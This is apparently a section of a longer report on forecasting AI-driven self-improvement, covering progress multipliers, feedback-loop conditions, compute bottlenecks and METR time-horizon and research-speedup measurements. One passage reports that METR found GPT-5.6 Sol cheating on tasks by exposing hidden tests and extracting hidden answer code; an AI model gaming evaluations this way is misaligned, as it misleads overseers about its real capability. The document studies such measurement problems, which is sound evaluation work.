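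But Amdahl's law covers only how long a research cycle takes, not how much the company learns from it. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is poor at running experiments but superb at choosing them. If its choices taught the company three times as much per experiment, progress would triple without any step getting faster. Second Thoughts accepts that better research taste could make up the shortfall. The slow steps therefore limit an AI that only codes, but might not limit one with superhuman research taste.

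There is little evidence on how much research taste speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. These answers describe differences among people, but AI 2027's later milestones require the advantage to keep growing far beyond the best person.

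### What a multiplier does to a gap

A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company learns as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without, its multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that the company doesn't add much computing power in either case. In the case without AI help, Kokotajlo and Lifland still let researchers use AI in a fixed role, such as producing training data or being the subject of an experiment, but researchers can't use it to choose, design or code the experiments.

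The multiplier is measured against people working on the same problems at the same date, when they may already have made the easy discoveries. A multiplier of 5 therefore does not mean five times today's pace. If research has become five times harder by then, a company with a multiplier of 5 improves its software only as fast as it does now.

To turn a multiplier into a date, a forecaster also needs the human-only time, which is how long the company's staff would take to reach the next milestone without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher at four years. With a constant multiplier of 5 the company would need about ten months, and with a constant multiplier of 25 about two. The multiplier should rise from 5 to 25 along the way, as the AI improves. If it rises geometrically with the work completed,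 it stands at about 11 halfway through, and the time is

(4/5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years,

or just under five months. For any gap with human-only time *H* and a multiplier that rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the formula is

time = (*H*/*m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁).

Applied to the median inputs, it comes close to the results of AI 2027's simulation for every gap:

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier at start and end | Years by the formula | Median years in the simulation |
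|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The simulation gives a lower figure for the first gap than the formula does, partly because the simulation includes the chance that the first superhuman coder can already do all AI research.

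Most of these inputs are judgment calls. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 19-year figure by assuming that people alone would need ten years of research at the 2025 rate to build an AI equal to their median researcher, and five more to build a superhuman AI researcher. Those five years would increase the total stock of research by half, from ten years' worth to 15. They treated the next gap as twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the stock must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. If the five-year step took ten years instead, the same calculation would give 60 years rather than 19, and the gap would take eleven months rather than under four.

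Their 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The arithmetic is sound and shows what someone has to believe to expect a takeoff within a year, but it adds no evidence that those beliefs are true.

The table also shows why progress accelerates in AI 2027. Each gap between milestones would take people alone about five times as long as the one before, so the research gets much harder. But the multiplier from AI at the start of each gap rises fivefold and then tenfold, which first offsets the added difficulty and then more than offsets it. If the multiplier had only doubled from one milestone to the next, each gap would have taken longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research.

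### When the loop feeds itself

Economists and AI forecasters have tried to state this race as a general condition. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one from Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off. Davidson defines *r* as the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort put into it doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

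Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of its software doubles the rate at which it works. Each new doubling then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much additional research as the last, done at twice the speed, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Each doubling therefore takes about 71% as long as the one before if *r* is 2, the same time if *r* is 1, and twice as long if *r* is 0.5, even with research fully automated.

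Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2, and that their own forecast implies about 4. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think *r* is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new methods need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses abilities that the old methods could not have reached with any realistic amount of computing power. They give the analogy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for such gains, which they think is too little. Nobody has a good way to measure these gains, so people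 who agree about past progress can still disagree about whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since become less confident of a runaway loop. It uses its AI Futures Model to test whether improvements in research taste alone could make each doubling of AI's effect on research come sooner than the last. It focuses on taste because faster coding helps less and less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. The result depends on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI gains taste as models improve, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

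The loop fails this test in the median case, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get quicker in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings, which multiply AI's effect on research by 32, would take about 7.4 years in the median case and 2.8 years at AI 2027's rate. The AI Futures Project adds that growing computing power and better coding also contribute to takeoff but aren't counted in the test, so takeoff can be quick even in simulations that fail it.

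The new model also corrects an error in AI 2027's forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project says the old forecast implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. With diminishing returns, a permanent doubling gives a burst of faster progress that fades as new ideas get harder to find, unless research effort keeps growing. This correction and a lower estimate of AI's help before the milestone together moved the model's forecast about two years later. People often make the same mistake in informal arguments when they go straight from "AI makes our researchers twice as fast" to "AI progress will be twice as fast from now on".

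Burtsev puts the condition in a form that resembles the reproduction number of a disease. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In the same way, a gain in AI's research ability amplifies itself if

*R* = *χa*/*σ* > 1.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and *σ* (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 8% harder. Then *R* is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect shrinks with each successive model. If the company improved its review and testing so that 90% of the benefit reached the next model, *R* would be 9/8, and the effect would grow.

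In this example, the company crosses the threshold by wasting less of what its AI produces, without making the AI more capable. Burtsev therefore argues that the loop need not begin at any particular level of intelligence. In his basic model, extra money and computers don't start the loop, because they speed up the gains and the hardening equally, so progress may become much faster while *R* stays at 0.75.

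An industry's *R* can exceed 1 even when no single company's does. In Burtsev's extension to several companies, each company can build on the others' published methods and shared tools, and on staff hired from them. If two equal companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own loops and gain another 0.4 from each other's improvements, their combined *R* is 1.1. A company that tested only its own loop would wrongly conclude that progress was not amplifying itself.

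Each gain has to wait for the next model to start doing research before it can contribute to further gains. Burtsev calculates that the growth rate of a self-amplifying gain cannot exceed ln *R* divided by this delay, however much research a company does. With an *R* of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the time each cycle takes as pivotal and neglected. It argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to lead to it. Progress may therefore be fairly slow even if each gain helps produce the next.

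The loop may also stop. In Burtsev's model, *σ* rises as researchers exhaust an approach to AI, until *R* falls below 1 again. A new approach could restart the loop. Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and nobody has yet measured *a*, *χ* and *σ* at a real company.

### An estimate from 2026 data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare such a condition with data. Its technical argument concerns self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant, and avoids the disputed phrase "recursive self-improvement".

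Their model has two loops. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find new algorithms. To measure each link, the economists use an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the combined effect of better algorithms on the discovery of further ones is above 1. After some rearrangement, the condition becomes a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

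| Term | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort | About 1, as each roughly triples every year |
| Effect of AI on research | Extra research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability | Unknown |
| Effect of algorithms on AI | Rise in capability from more efficient algorithms | About 6.5 |

Capability here means the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since 1 × 6.5 × the unknown term must exceed 1, the unknown term must exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

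Companies have roughly tripled their research effort each year to triple the efficiency of their algorithms. On these estimates, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, seven points nearly triple it. AI then supplies the growth in research effort that a company would otherwise have to buy, so the company can match last year's progress without additional staff or chips.

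To estimate how much each point speeds up engineers, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and a fourfold speed-up by the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

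They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the case that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. These gains also apply only to people's tasks, and research depends on computing power as well as labour, so the effect on research as a whole is probably smaller still.

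Other assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold. With Ho's figure, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough to pass it. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that efficiency in the first phase of training large models improves 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore smaller than the uncertainty about the threshold.

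An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the speed-up was still only 1.3-fold halfway through and then rose to fourfold, each of the last eight points raised it by about 15%. Nobody has published the figures that would rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is best read as weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining, on average, between early 2025 and mid-2026.

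They also show how such a loop could start and then stall. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, for the same reason that faster coding only doubled the speed of research in the first example. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its output. Progress would come in spurts, each lasting until the part that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the cost.

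The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI may become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a test can quickly show whether a change worked, without becoming as good at law, management or choosing a research programme. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. If so, rapid gains on coding and mathematics benchmarks would be poor evidence of rapid gains elsewhere.

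### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics of runaway progress often argue that hardware will limit it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work, and only 10% for the final training of released models. If every useful idea needs an experiment and every experiment needs scarce chips, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

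The outcome depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. If a company can replace a large experiment with careful thought and several small ones, extra AI researchers remain useful when chips run short. If it can't, the value of extra researchers falls quickly. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

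Kokotajlo and Lifland account for the shortage of computing power. They start with a company whose employees all work thirty times faster on the same chips, which leaves each employee with one-thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading companies, where research needs more computing power, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying the thirtyfold speedup by 22% gives progress about seven times faster than today's.

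By their figures, the shortage of chips removes more than three-quarters of the speed-up, but what remains is still large. They then adjust upward for having thirty times as many workers, all as good as the company's best, and downward for the lack of variety among them, which brings the multiplier to about 26. The structure of this reply is reasonable, but the poll is its weak point. It asked six people in a less demanding field about a tenfold cut, while the forecast depends on the effect of a thirtyfold cut at a leading company.

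Their other replies concern quality. AI models have become much better with the same amount of computing power, and companies pay enormous salaries to their best researchers, which would make little sense if only chips mattered. Both facts show that talent matters now, but not how much a further thousandfold increase would be worth. The objection is that additional talent would become less valuable as the supply grew.

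Computing power may also limit how much a company gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs and done much less for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise AI ability only while the company has enough training power to use them. In that case, if AI discovered ten years' worth of improvements in a month, the company would still have to wait for more computing power to benefit from them all. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small models.

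The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model. It could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not, though the acceleration would be slower because companies must build the data centres. Local opposition can also stop data-centre projects, as it did with at least 20 in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

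Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone adds almost nothing, computing power is the bottleneck.

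### Friction and feedback from outside

Even with plenty of chips, each addition of AI labour may contribute less than the last. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models keep producing further models, bigger gains from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but thinks friction will break these conditions, and he calls the likely result "lossy self-improvement". The more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they repeat one another's work. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

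In Burtsev's terms, Lambert expects *χ* to fall as the amount of AI work rises. Burtsev allows for this, because a company can test only so many changes at once and its people can review only so much, as Anthropic has already found. But a fall in *χ* slows the loop and may not end it, because *a* may rise faster. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses grow at least as quickly as the models improve, and companies have a strong incentive to use the better models to reduce those losses.

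He is also sceptical of AI 2027's numbers. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it "very unlikely" that AI progress could go from twice to a hundred times its normal speed within a few years, counting the time experiments take. He sees no sign that language models are on a path like that of AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human Go players through reinforcement learning in that one narrow domain.

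AI 2027's scenario ends with AI research running 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. According to Second Thoughts, that could happen if AI chose experiments that were ten times as informative, learned five times as much from each, avoided the bugs that ruin half of them, and ran each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the scenario requires all four or their equivalent.

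Some of the necessary information may exist only outside the company. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which gathered at night in a rented car park in San Francisco and began honking at one another, something nobody on the development team had foreseen. If AI has to learn to run a business or treat patients from similar surprises, the loop can run only as fast as those surprises occur. This is a strong objection to the late milestones in AI 2027, which cover every cognitive task. It matters less for the superhuman AI researcher, who works mostly on computers the company controls.

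The milestones' definitions also rule out one version of the Amdahl objection, which is that tasks people still do at their old speed will limit progress. If those tasks made up 1% of the work, progress could speed up at most a hundredfold unless the results also got better. But AI 2027 defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the whole job thirty times faster than the best person, which leaves no tasks for people to do at their old speed. A sceptic can still argue that companies will take much longer than forecast to build such an AI, or that chips and the outside world will slow it down once it is built. Settling either claim requires evidence beyond Amdahl's law.

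### A milestone without a loop, and a loop without a milestone

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Forethought describes a modern version of this hypothesis, in which AI that can handle the entire development cycle sets off a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that an explosion would necessarily follow. In their model, progress can slow even when AI does research as well and as cheaply as people, because ideas become harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck.

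A company's progress can slow down even after its AI reaches autonomous self-replacement and its research is completely automated. If the first successor takes six months and each later one of similar merit takes 20% longer than the one before, the fifth takes just over a year and the tenth about two and a half.

AI progress can become self-reinforcing while a company still employs a thousand researchers who choose every project and approve every training run. This happens if each new model raises the researchers' productivity by a greater percentage than the difficulty of the next improvement increases. The company might not have reached human-speed equivalence, and an observer who watched only for full automation would miss the change.

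A company could detect a self-sustaining loop by tracking two figures for each new model. The first is how much more research its teams complete with the new model than with the old one on the same chips. The second is how much more research the next improvement of equal size requires than the last one did. If the first figure stays above the second over several models, the company has evidence of such a loop, regardless of what its AI can do alone.

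## Tests on fixed tasks

The easiest evidence to gather about these milestones comes from tests that give every AI model the same tasks and grade the results automatically. Evaluators can rerun them on each new model and plot a trend. But someone has to set the goal and write the grading program first, which limits the tests to work that a program can check. The tests are therefore relevant mainly to human-speed equivalence, and much more to the engineering it requires than to the research taste.

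### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring difficulty by how long each task takes people. It introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 summary of the work reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and suggests this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

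METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task, even if a fourth person gave up after eight hours.

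An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*].

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in METR's data, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.6. Extrapolating the same curve gives a 90% success rate on tasks of about 18 minutes and 95% on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could decide the result.

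A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, a sign of superhuman speed on small pieces of work. A model with a 12-hour horizon may also have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular 12-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when the model had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only ones where running it again would have helped.

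### A series that outgrew its tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The first three rows below come from its figures at the time, and the next two come from the data that Metavert read in October. METR corrected a statistical error between those dates, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
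|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

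Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the starting date. METR found that they doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The slowest rate amounts to 3.6-fold growth a year and the fastest to 17-fold. Anthropic uses a middle figure of about four months per doubling, or eightfold growth a year.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Anyone who compared figures from the two suites could have mistaken the change in tasks for faster AI progress.

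*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times behind these figures. METR treats each time as exact, even when only a few people finished the task, or when nobody did and METR used an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which might also change the doubling time. The check is a single forum post with mostly AI-written code, but it gives some reason to trust the growth rate more than any one horizon.

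METR also ran out of hard tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. By February, METR (2026) considered the suite nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's estimated time horizon of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the suite as much as the model's ability.

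The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if they have to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that horizons are shorter at higher success rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at only four hours. But METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so a stricter requirement mostly delays the same result. If it makes the horizon ten times shorter, making up the difference takes 3.3 more doublings, or a little over a year at four months each.

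### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed a hidden set of tests by packing code into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

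The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The values differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at such tasks, with four honest successes, four cheating attempts and two honest failures. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, 67% if it discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if it counts them as successes. The model's horizon is therefore shorter than those tasks under the usual method and longer under the other two.

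Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for the wrong skill. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are equally hard, but a model may cheat most when honest work is failing. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three values robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

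A model that scores well by cheating is further from autonomous self-replacement than its score suggests, because the next model in a self-improvement loop would inherit any faked improvements.

### The November 2026 update

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. One of these models is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The same report says task length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

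This horizon of a working week can't safely be compared directly with the earlier 16 hours, because the tasks are new. But it agrees with an estimate that Naam cites from Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used an index of Anthropic's models to extrapolate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful ones available. It is also at the high end of what Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast in January for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She wrote in March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

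The update also tested judgment, where the models did worse. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks are closer to research taste than debugging is, and the results suggest that a week-long horizon on software tasks does not carry over to deciding what research is worth doing.

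### What horizon would an Automated Coder need?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will replace a company's coding staff by extending the time-horizon trend to the level an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows that level, and estimates differ widely. At an 80% success rate, Kokotajlo's median estimate is one year of work and Lifland's is 125 years, while Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder started from about a month.

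These numbers can differ so much because METR's tasks are simpler than a coder's job. They come with clear instructions and do not require knowledge of a company's history. A forecaster can account for this by separately estimating the difficulties these tasks leave out, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, or by requiring a much longer horizon on the tasks.

The human times also need correcting. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would need less time. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a one-week horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about half a day of an experienced employee's work.

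It is also unclear what counts as a 125-year task. METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Suppose fifty engineers spend two and a half years, or 125 years of labour, building a system for training models. If agents can divide the system into month-long pieces that fit together, agents with a one-month horizon might be able to build it. If every design choice affects all the others, the system is closer to a single 125-year task. Real projects fall in between, and dividing them well is part of an engineer's skill.

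The disagreement affects dates less than one might expect from the numbers, because the horizon grows exponentially. The table below starts from Naam's figure of four hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and assumes a 2,000-hour working year.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time at 4 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 5.4 | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
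| One year | 9.0 | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |
| 125 years | 15.9 | 5.3 years | 9.3 years |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's requirements differ by a factor of 125, which is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the faster rate. The choice between the two doubling times has a larger effect on the date for Lifland's requirement, moving it by four years.

The trend may not stay exponential either. According to the AI Futures Project, it could slow if growth in chips, investment and skilled labour slows, or speed up if AI helps with research. Its forecasters also argue that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If so, the last doublings before the milestone would be the quickest, and going from a horizon of one year to one of 125 years would take even less time.

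METR could not check any of these thresholds directly. It would have to pay professionals to spend a year on each test task, and the models would be obsolete before the professionals finished. Any forecast of the Automated Coder will therefore extend the trend well beyond the longest task anyone has timed.

### Fifty-two times faster at one job

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a fixed task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

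This is good evidence of superhuman performance at one step of AI research, optimising code when the goal and the checks are fixed. An agent can repeatedly rewrite the program and time it, and each test shows within minutes whether the change made it faster. Anthropic calls the task a miniature version of an experimental research loop, but people have already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

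The program runs 52 times faster, but research involves much more than running it. Suppose a team spends 20 of every 100 hours waiting for small training runs. If those runs became 52 times faster, the wait would fall to under half an hour and the whole cycle to about 80 hours, so the team would work only 1.24 times as fast. It would gain more if it used the saved time to run extra experiments, but it would still have to choose useful ones.

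A real training program may also have much less room to improve. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code runs at less than 2% of the speed it could reach. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips has strong reasons not to run its main training program that slowly.

The human figure measures what one researcher can do in less than a working day, and a team with several weeks might get much further. A fair comparison would plot the best result so far against the time or money spent, for both people and AI.

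### People and agents on equal budgets

METR made an early comparison of this kind in 2024 with RE-Bench, which is now part of its time-horizon suite. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same problems with the same time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the experiment showed that whether humans or AI score higher can depend on the time allowed.

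A newer METR test measures spending instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI produce the same improvement. The AI produces more improvement on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The budget covers labour, the AI itself and the computing power for experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have made 82 documented improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that a further 1% speed-up costs roughly $2,500 and takes a person about 16 hours, most of which goes into ideas that fail.

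Six AI models started from the volunteers' 78th record, set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make gains, but careful checks showed that these were random noise. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,300 across the six models.

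The gap between this result and the 52-fold speed-up is large, even though AI had to make a training program faster in both tests. The models and rules differ, but the starting point probably explains much of the gap. Volunteers had already found the easy improvements to the speedrun, so the agents needed ideas that dozens of earlier attempts had missed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. Experts have given companies' own training code similar attention, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to what agents would add there.

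The speedrun is also a more demanding test of human-speed equivalence, because agents have to decide which improvements to try. On this evidence, mid-2026 models were competitive with people for small gains but fell behind on larger ones. However, METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or other autumn models.

### Reproducing papers and training models

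CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce published research. The model gets the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

To reproduce a paper, an agent must install old software, follow someone else's methods and repair whatever no longer works. A researcher who wants to build on earlier work needs the same skills, so saturating the benchmark removes one obstacle to human-speed equivalence. But the paper already supplies the question and an answer, so even a perfect score would not show whether the AI would have thought of the experiment, or would notice if the paper's conclusion did not follow from its results.

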